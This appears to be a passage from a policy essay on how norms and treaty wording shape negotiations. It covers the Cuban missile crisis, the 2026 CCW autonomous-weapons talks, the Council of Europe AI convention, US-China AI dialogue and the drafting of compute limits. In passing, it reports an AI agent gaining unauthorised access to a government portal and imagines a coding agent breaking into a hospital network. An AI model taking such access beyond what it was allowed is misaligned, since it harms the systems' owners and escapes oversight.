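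But Robert Kennedy did appeal to a norm when he invoked Pearl Harbor. He told the group that a sneak attack was not in the country's traditions and that it would affect America's position in the world. He cited no treaty, so a search of the records for legal objections alone would miss his argument. It is harder to know how much weight to give the argument, since he had other reasons for preferring a blockade.

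Legal advice more clearly influenced how the United States carried out the blockade. Meeker joined the group that planned it, and the plan included approaching Latin American leaders. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that on 23 October the United States asked an emergency session of the OAS to authorise a quarantine. The OAS agreed that day, and the operation began the next morning.

Robert Kennedy had worried that a failed or delayed vote would put the president in an impossible position. An administration that saw no value in legal approval would have had little reason to take that risk. But a vote would also show that the region supported Washington, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told the group that the Soviets considered legality important. Even the delay between the announcement and the start of the operation has another explanation, since Thompson wanted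 to give Moscow at least 24 hours to instruct its ships' captains.

The word "quarantine" also had legal advantages. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, only states at war have the right to impose a blockade in the full sense. The United States had insisted in 1902 that Britain could not blockade Venezuela without declaring war. The 19 October memorandum nevertheless advised that if the United States did declare a blockade, it should claim all the usual wartime rights, so the memorandum evidently treated a milder word as legally unnecessary. "Quarantine" sounded less like an act of war, which would have appealed to Kennedy for political reasons as well.

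At the end of the morning session on 19 October, Meeker told Robert Kennedy that the quarantine would need an OAS vote to be lawful. Kennedy answered, "That's all political; it's not legal." He then told Katzenbach, half joking, to remember whom he was working for. Kennedy later said that the OAS vote gave the quarantine its legal basis. The account of the session comes from a lawyer's notes, which may give the legal discussion more prominence than it had for others in the room. The president was not there, so the notes cannot show what persuaded him.

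## Norms at work in AI negotiations

Researchers can check what Kennedy's advisers said in October 1962 because Meeker's notes are now public. Comparable records of the AI negotiations of 2026 will probably stay closed for decades. But some draft wording became public within hours, and governments published accounts of what they had agreed. These sources are enough to look for two of the signs described earlier: whether states narrowed their demands when others cited a rule, and what they gave up to change a word.

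### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the CCW, the treaty under which talks on cluster munitions had stalled. Almost all of the CCW's restrictions are in its five protocols, each of which covers one type of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. Adding a protocol requires the consensus of all 128 parties.

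The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference. Russia began the week by blocking the agenda. According to the legal news service Jurist, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

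Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced the text through the closed sessions that followed. Løvold wants a treaty and is scathing about the outcome, but gives an unusually detailed account of the wording:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments"; mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
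| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
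| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The biggest concession was dropping the word "protocol". Under the CCW, a protocol is a treaty, whereas an instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a list of good practices. Without that word, the pro-treaty states could no longer say that the conference had agreed to make law. The term "framework protocol" probably appealed mainly because it kept the word "protocol". Løvold reports that hardly anyone seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached.

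### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

Besides raising procedural objections, Russia argued that international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, already applies to autonomous weapons. That law requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It forbids attacks expected to harm civilians excessively relative to the military advantage, and it requires commanders to take precautions. None of these duties depends on the type of weapon. A commander who releases a machine that cannot tell a tractor from a tank is already breaking the law, so on this view a new treaty would add little.

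The majority answered that governments had not designed these rules for automated targeting. Suppose a commander sends drones into a district to destroy armoured vehicles, and an hour later one drone finds a vehicle parked beside a school bus. Someone has to judge whether the likely harm to the children would be excessive, but the commander doesn't know about the bus, and software has no legal duties. An accurate enough machine satisfies the law if only results matter, but if a person must make the judgement, a weapon that chooses its own targets is a problem however accurate it is. Existing treaties don't clearly settle which the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

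Much of the argument over verbs was about this question. To "codify" law is to write down what already binds states, while to "develop" it is to add something new. By agreeing to a text that mainly clarified existing law, states would have accepted Russia's argument before drafting any rules. The text would also have allowed new rules only "where necessary", so Russia could have argued in each case that a new rule was unnecessary.

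An earlier agreement made the majority's position harder to defend. In 2019 all the CCW's parties endorsed a principle that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully" to autonomous weapons. The pro-treaty states had good reason to want this, because without it a government might claim that the technology was too new for the old rules. But Russia can now use the same principle to argue against adding new rules. If its opponents reply that the law has a gap, they come close to saying that whatever the law doesn't cover is legal until a treaty forbids it. The ICRC avoids this problem by arguing that existing law already limits these weapons and that states should add specific rules to it.

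The United States opposed a treaty for a different reason. It favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions because of how far it thought states should bind themselves. This position did not depend on existing law being complete, since voluntary norms could also fill gaps. The two main opponents of a treaty therefore did not need to agree on whether the law was complete, and a convincing answer to Russia's legal argument would not have addressed the American objection.

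Russia also cited a 2024 working paper of its own, in which it argued that the experts had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests within the consensus framework. Like the large and small states in Elster's account of the Philadelphia convention, each side had a respectable principle that supported its whole demand, and Russia could invoke the existing law of war to oppose a new one.

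### Did the words matter, or only the veto?

The consensus rule is the simplest explanation for the result. A large majority was willing to negotiate a treaty, but two military powers were not, and the majority, facing a veto, narrowed its demands step by step until those two powers stopped objecting. The successive drafts offer little evidence that humanitarian law shaped the result, and nothing in the accounts of the week suggests that Russia or the United States narrowed a demand because somebody cited the law.

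The veto explains less well why Russia spent another hour and a half after two in the morning removing "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" from the text. By two, the text already said that states would negotiate "by consensus" and left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia could already block any result it disliked, so it had no need to remove those words if wording made no difference.

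The word "negotiate" has some established legal meaning. In the 1969 case over the North Sea seabed, the ICJ held that states with a duty to negotiate must do so meaningfully, which they fail to do if they insist on their own position without considering any change. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Non-nuclear states have cited that clause against Russia and the United States for more than fifty years, and in 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to sue the nuclear powers over it. A conference mandate is much weaker than a treaty obligation, but a government that has agreed to negotiate prohibitions will still find it more awkward to argue two years later that there is nothing to prohibit.

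On the other hand, the verb in a mandate has been a poor guide to the outcome. In 2007 the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, and four years later they gave up without one. In 2002 they had agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind by wars, without settling whether it would be binding, and within a year they adopted a binding protocol. "Elaborate" can also lead to a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the UN resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted the convention in 2024, though in this case the mandate had specified a "convention" from the start.

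Russia's persistence may also have had little to do with the meaning of the word. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing any negotiation. Other delegates suspected the familiar tactic of gaining leverage by claiming that the government at home will not budge. If the claim was true, somebody in Moscow cared about the word, but if it was a bluff, Russia may only have wanted to see how much more the majority would give up when everyone was tired.

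The concessions states made over the wording don't settle the question. Russia got a different verb without any public concession, so the episode shows that it preferred "elaborate" but not how strongly. The majority gave up the protocol, then the presumption of a protocol, then the mention of prohibitions, and received a two-year process that includes the states whose weapons worry it most. The majority evidently placed some value on those words, or it would have conceded them on Monday. Fearon's point about lasting deals applies only indirectly, since the mandate runs for two years but any protocol could last for decades.

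The veto alone also doesn't explain why Russia and the United States accepted a mandate at all, since they could have blocked that too. One likely reason is that the majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW and its consensus rule, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had already voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further talks on autonomous weapons. A treaty made this way would not bind Russia or the United States, but it could stigmatise their autonomous weapons, as the 2008 treaty helped stigmatise cluster munitions. An open-ended process in Geneva gives the majority a reason to wait, though Løvold thinks it should stop waiting and pursue a treaty elsewhere.

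On this evidence, the consensus rule explains why the conference did not order a treaty, and the majority's ability to leave helps explain why it still produced something. The dispute over the verb modestly supports the idea that governments expect words to constrain them, though it does not show that words actually do.

Governments began disputing what the new text meant on the day they agreed it. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference. The ministry welcomed a mandate to draft an instrument "aimed at regulating" the use of autonomous weapons and called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". If the talks have produced a draft by 2028, the Swiss description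 will help supporters of a treaty more than their own complaints will, because it comes from the chair and treats regulation as the agreed purpose.

### A treaty that asks each party how it will comply

The Council of Europe got further than the CCW, partly by letting governments postpone their main disagreement. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Between 2022 and 2024 its members negotiated a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The talks excluded national defence from the start, so they did not cover autonomous weapons. The hardest questions were whether the treaty should cover private companies and how far it should exempt national security.

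The United States wanted the treaty to cover public authorities, with each government free to decide whether to extend it to companies. Several other non-EU countries were sympathetic. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies as well. Campaign groups argued that an AI treaty made little sense if it left out the firms that build most AI systems.

Each side could draw on its own law. The European Convention on Human Rights binds all the Council's members, and its court has held since the 1980s that governments must sometimes protect people from one another as well as from the state. The rights in the US Constitution mostly restrict only the government, and Congress had passed no general law on AI that a treaty could rely on. The EU also had a strong fallback, because it was about to adopt its own AI Act, which regulates companies. It could control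 AI in Europe without the convention, but if it wanted other countries to accept similar principles, it needed the convention and needed the Americans to sign it.

As late as December 2023 the draft still set out alternative versions of the article on scope. The final version treats public and private bodies differently:

| Whose use of AI | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| Public authorities, and companies acting for them | Apply the convention |
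| Other companies | "Address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose, and declare how it will do so: by applying the convention's principles or by "other appropriate measures" |
| Activities to protect national security | Nothing under the convention, "with the understanding" that the activities respect international law and democratic institutions |

The United States got its choice, since "other appropriate measures" could mean almost anything from legislation to voluntary guidelines, and the EU got a vague duty that covers companies everywhere. Each government has to state in writing what it will do about private firms, then report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Anyone who thinks the measures inadequate can cite the declaration against the government, but the government may amend it at any time to replace an awkward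 promise.

The national security exemption was easier for the EU to accept than its rhetoric about human rights might suggest. France and other member states had insisted on a similar exemption in the AI Act, which does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could hardly tell Washington that such an exemption was unprincipled. The exemption also changes less than it seems to for members of the Council of Europe, because the European Convention on Human Rights contains no general exception for national security. A member whose intelligence service uses AI to monitor journalists would still have to answer to the court in Strasbourg, though the United States would not.

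This looks more like a norm shaping a bargain than anything that happened in Geneva. Without the European case law, the demand to cover companies would have rested mainly on the EU's wish to export its regulation. Power can also explain much of it, since the EU had a market American firms wanted to sell in and the United States had most of those firms. A clause that lets each side keep its existing practice may also have little effect on either, much as Russia's Kyoto target required nothing new of Russia.

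The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel, the EU and six smaller European countries signed that day, and others including Canada and Japan signed later. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council. No signatory ratified it in the first year. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but ratification under its successor looks unlikely. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), President Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The signature still obliges the United States not to defeat the treaty's purpose unless it makes clear that it will not join, but the treaty's obligations are so loose that it is hard to think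 of an act that would defeat its purpose.

### One dialogue with two names

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen while there for a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The two governments had spent most of the year arranging to talk about AI. Their previous official dialogue on the subject was in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that even then Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

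When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the leaders agreed to try again to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed a few days later. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said talks could begin within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. By late July the governments had not set a date, and a source told Quartz (2026) that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones.

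Neither the US nor the Chinese government was receptive to slowing AI down, and each argued publicly that limits would benefit the other. In September several American AI executives called for stricter regulation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it would require cooperation with China. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States.

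They nevertheless agreed, when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, to a regular dialogue and a channel through which each side could warn the other about AI incidents. The two governments published separate accounts of the agreement. China's account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists it seventh of eight items.

| | White House | Chinese government |
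|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese list doesn't use it. So the governments' accounts differ even on whether they agreed on a name for what they were discussing.

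This could matter because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities. If an ordinary coding agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other, a government that wanted to keep quiet could say that the agent was not superintelligent, so there was no SI incident to report. Washington would struggle to make that argument because its own president uses the term for all AI. Beijing has no such excuse under its text, so the difference in names is not much of a loophole.

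The word "incidents" leaves a bigger gap. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Shortly before the next summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In June an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the channel had existed then, the United States could have kept the incident from China without contradicting either account.

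Older agreements were more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Both governments knew what a detonation was, but AI incidents range from a chatbot's lie to an attack on a power grid. Negotiators would have had to decide which incidents to list while each new model was producing kinds they had not seen before.

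### What Shenzhen added

According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November that he wanted the next meeting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That is closer to the technical talks China had asked for in July than to Bessent's aims in May. His position may have shifted, or he may have been describing a different part of the agenda. The Geneva talks can be traced through successive drafts, but none are available for this negotiation. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

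Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, which Washington had tightened that Monday. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It attributes nothing about AI to Trump. It says that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but does not use that phrase about AI and mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

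The American version came from a television interview. Back in the United States on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, and counted it among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
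- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. The third concerns only the launch of an operation, so software could choose the targets once a general had started it. Even the strictest version would be easy to satisfy formally, because an officer who approves several hundred targets in a few minutes is "involved" in each decision. It is hard to imagine either government wanting to launch a major operation with no human involved, so a promise not to do so may not change what either government does.

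It is also uncertain whether China regards this as an agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it concerns AI in general and expresses what Xi urged rather than what the leaders agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a further agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that isn't in the Chinese account either.

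The joint text that the two leaders agreed with President Vladimir Putin the same day was an obvious place to write something down about AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on the UN, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. It reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that goes back to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. It doesn't mention AI. Perhaps Putin objected, or nobody proposed it. The omission is still telling, because the text committed the three leaders to very little. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin himself said that it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

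Bessent, a cabinet member, gave the interview on the last scheduled day of the Geneva conference. He said that humans must always be involved in military decisions, while American diplomats were helping to keep a binding rule on the subject out of the CCW's mandate. The two positions are compatible, since a government can accept a principle and refuse a treaty about it. But the pro-treaty states now have an American statement that is simpler and stronger than anything the conference produced, and they can ask what the United States would lose by writing it down. A treasury secretary's television interview is a weak basis for rhetorical entrapment, and Washington can say that Bessent was speaking loosely. The United States also needs other governments' approval less than Britain did over cluster munitions.

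### How much was there to draw on?

The norms that American and Chinese negotiators could cite are very new. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in November 2023. In 2024 each backed the other's first General Assembly resolution on AI. In November of that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. This limited record also has gaps, since China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and the United States refused.

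None of these texts is binding, and none has a tribunal or a body of rulings behind it, so they barely change either side's fallback. If the dialogue fails, the United States can go on restricting chips and China can go on building its own. In the cotton and lumber disputes, by contrast, a ruling gave the complainant something to collect or a means of retaliating.

"Human control" is the best candidate for a focal point. It appears in the Lima statement, in Xi's remarks in Shenzhen and, in slightly different words, in Bessent's. It has been the central phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons for a decade. Two governments with little time and even less trust can agree on this existing phrase without either having to adopt one the other invented. That may be why the two governments reached an understanding on this subject in Shenzhen but not on others, such as testing models before release.

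The meaning of human control is much less settled. The United States has long preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows weapons that pick targets after a person has launched them. China told the CCW in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but a working paper it submitted that year defined them so narrowly that a weapon fell outside the ban if a person could still switch it off. Hardly any weapon that an army would want meets that definition. Both governments can therefore endorse human control sincerely and still build much the same weapons as before.

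Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. If the norm has any effect beyond supplying a phrase, the first sign would be both governments publishing an identically worded sentence on military AI, as they did after Lima.

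## Drafting an AI agreement that its parties will try to bend

If the United States and China ever adopt the same wording on AI, each will still expect the other to look for a way around it. Drafters cannot prevent such attempts, but they can affect what explanation a government has to give when it bends the text, who hears it, and how easily the other parties can answer it.

A limit on computing power makes a good test case because most proposals for a binding AI agreement include one. Developers train a model through an enormous number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that gradually adjust its internal settings, or parameters. More computation generally makes the model more capable. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, but inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation they have performed.

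### One clause, three drafts

The simplest version sets a number and stops there:

> No party shall carry out, or allow within its jurisdiction, a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. It divides the work into five runs of 8 × 10²³, saving the parameters at the end of each run and loading them to start the next. The company loses almost nothing by doing this, since developers routinely save and reload a model during training in case the hardware fails. With 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, it could complete all five runs in less than five days. That figure assumes the same efficiency as an estimate by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation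 of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Under the bare limit, the company's government doesn't have to say anything. If a rival complains, it can reply that no run exceeded the limit, which is letter compliance. The Vienna Convention requires states to read a treaty in good faith and in the light of its purpose, so the rival can argue that five runs on one model count as one run. But the rival first has to establish what the purpose was, and the government can point out that the negotiators wrote "training run" when they could have written "model".

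A second draft states the purpose:

> This limit is meant to prevent the creation of models more capable than a single run of that size could produce.

Now the short reply fails, because the finished model is plainly more capable than that. The government might instead say that the first run created the model and the other four adapted it for customers. The rival can answer that adaptation usually takes a small share of the computation, but here it took four-fifths. The government can still choose when to reply, or whether to reply at all.

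A stated purpose also creates a new way to bend the rule. A government could say that a weather model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP threatens nobody, so exceeding the limit is consistent with the limit's purpose. Drafters could prevent this by adding that the purpose can justify applying the limit more broadly but never relaxing it.

The third draft keeps the purpose and adds a duty:

> If a party doubts that training elsewhere complies with this article, the party responsible for that training shall explain it to a joint commission within ten days.

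The government now has to answer by a fixed date, to specialists who will ask which saved parameters each run started from. Its rival can also use whichever interpretation it chooses. Saying that the later runs don't count would let the rival's companies split their own training in the same way, perhaps at ten times the scale, while saying that they do count would admit a breach. If the government fears its rival's next model more than it wants its own, it has a good reason to rein in the company.

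| Draft | What the state must say | To whom | What the others can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare limit | Nothing, or that no single run exceeded the limit | Anyone who complains | Five runs on one model are one run, if that is what the negotiators meant |
| Limit with a purpose | That the finished model does not defeat the purpose | Anyone who complains, whenever it likes | The later runs made the model more capable than the limit allows |
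| Limit with a purpose and a duty to explain | How the runs relate to each other, and why their total doesn't matter | The joint commission, within ten days | The records show continuous training, or "then we will do the same" |

The explanation may be false, as the Soviet account of the Krasnoyarsk radar was. The duty to explain is therefore much more useful if the company must also keep training records that the commission can check.

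Drafters could also close this loophole directly, by counting all the computation that goes into a model, however many runs it takes. A 1976 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach to limiting nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. It treated explosions no more than five seconds and 40 kilometres apart as a group, and limited the group's total yield as well as the yield of each explosion.

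A counting rule is worth having, but it creates new boundaries that parties can exploit. For example, a company could train one model, use it to write training material for a second, and claim that the first model's computation doesn't count towards the second's total. It makes sense to write precise rules for the evasions drafters can foresee, and to rely on the agreement's purpose and the duty to explain for the rest.

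### How three proposals would handle the split run

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft has 15 articles and bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It doesn't say whether successive runs on one model add up, but a company that split its training would meet other obstacles. Once a model has had its initial training, each later run has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, so the company would need more than 30 further runs to reach its target. (The commentary says that this lower limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement, which would give the company's lawyers something to work with.)

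The company would also have to report every run above 10²² FLOP before it began, hand over the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspectors who saw one run loading the results of another could refuse. The company would have to persuade them before training, when it could still change its plans. But either government could hold up the other's harmless projects and ask for something in return for approving them.

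Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that uses a computation threshold only as a first filter. AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model above the threshold, and governments would have to pause its development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. The institutes would also set the threshold and decide how to count computation, so they could add the five runs together without amending the treaty. They could ask the developer for a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. The developer, as well as its government, would then have to explain itself. The proposal doesn't list a procedure for settling disagreements, which matters if an American institute and its Chinese counterpart reach opposite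 conclusions.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a limit on computation is in place and asks how states should relax or leave it.

| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | Ban, with possible exceptions | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Ban, with a threshold that rises in steps |
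| Who decides the details | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | AI safety institutes | A new organisation proposes when to relax the limit, and the parties must agree |
| Doubtful cases | An explanation within five days, then a council | No dispute procedure listed | No dispute procedure proposed |
| Duration | Unlimited | Not specified | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
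| Exit | 12 months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters | No exit clause listed | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

### What a sharp threshold costs

A number is easier to agree on than a definition of dangerous AI. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk. These figures are all powers of ten. No technical change occurs between 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but negotiators can expect each other to settle on the rounder figure, as players do in Schelling's coordination puzzles.

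Developers will also plan around a precise limit on computation. They may stay just below it, or choose a counting method that makes their total look smaller. Scher and colleagues anticipate one such method. Chips can do the same calculation at different levels of numerical precision, so their draft agreement counts either the operations performed or the equivalent in a standard format, whichever is larger.

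Algorithmic progress is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10²³. Some researchers therefore want to review thresholds every couple of months, but a number that changes so often is a poor focal point, and each review gives both sides another chance to bargain.

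Negotiators faced a milder form of this problem in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Because nobody could predict a bomb's yield exactly, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, but that either side could ask to discuss them. An AI agreement could treat small overshoots the same way, but the commission would have to keep a record of them, or parties would soon use the terms "slight" and "accidental" as loopholes.

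### Exceptions and the power to interpret

Japan could stretch the exception for scientific whaling because it issued its own permits. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the joint technical body would grant exceptions, such as for medical AI or self-driving cars, and the United States and China could each veto them. This is much safer than letting each government exempt its own companies, but an American hospital might have to wait for China's consent for its model. Several other proposals exempt an international research institute, but Scholefield and colleagues reject this exemption.

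The draft also leaves research on specific applications, such as scientific discovery, unrestricted if it doesn't advance "general cognitive capabilities". A company building a general-purpose model could easily describe it as a tool for chemists, and the company's government would probably be the first to decide whether that was true.

If the parties disagreed, the technical body would clarify the definition, and a serious dispute would go to an Executive Council. The council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. The text doesn't exclude a member from decisions about its own conduct. Taken literally, it would let the United States block a finding that it had broken the agreement, or block a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The council could judge any other party, but the two countries with the most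 advanced AI would mainly face each other's objections.

Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has a different default. A challenge inspection there goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. An AI agreement with a two-member council could let an inspection proceed unless both members agree to cancel it. Governments would worry about rivals using inspections to spy, which the draft partly addresses by allowing at most 20 a year in each country. States may also leave a stronger right to inspect unused, as no state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

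### Explaining in private or in public

The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission is an obvious model for a joint body. It met at least twice a year to discuss compliance and ambiguous situations, and kept its proceedings private. In the 1970s this worked fairly well, and the commission could settle complaints without either side having to admit a violation. The United States complained that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar in missile tests, and the Soviets soon stopped. The Soviets objected to shelters that hid American missile silos from satellites, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

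Privacy makes it easier to change position, as it did at the Philadelphia convention, but it also hides a bad explanation from legislators, allies and scientists who might punish the government that gave it. An AI agreement could get some of the benefits of both privacy and publicity by keeping explanations private for, say, a month and publishing them if the dispute continued. Governments would still want to withhold company secrets and anything that revealed how their spies had detected the problem.

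A joint body also has to work quickly. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The answer would then take about as long as the company's five-day training schedule. The Soviet Union kept up its false explanation of the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years.

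In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. It could grow into such a body if they settled which events require them to use it.

### Leaving with a reason

A state can leave most treaties. Article X of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and say what the events were. Nobody has to approve the reasons, but others can dispute and negotiate about them.

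In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing American military exercises with South Korea and what it considered unfair nuclear inspections. The United States, Britain and Russia publicly questioned whether these were the "extraordinary events" that the treaty requires for withdrawal. After talks with Washington, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

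In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again and claimed that only one day of its earlier notice period remained, which also bent the exit clause. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise this withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. The duty to give notice and reasons helped start a negotiation in 1993, but it could not stop a determined North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

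The draft by Scher and colleagues borrows the phrase about extraordinary events but doesn't require the departing state to say what the events were. This omission is odd because the reason could matter a great deal. A state might be leaving because a country outside the agreement was catching up, which the other parties could help to prevent. If it gave no reason, they might assume that it wanted to build superintelligence itself. Adding the missing sentence from Article X would have little downside, though a government might have to reveal some intelligence to make its case.

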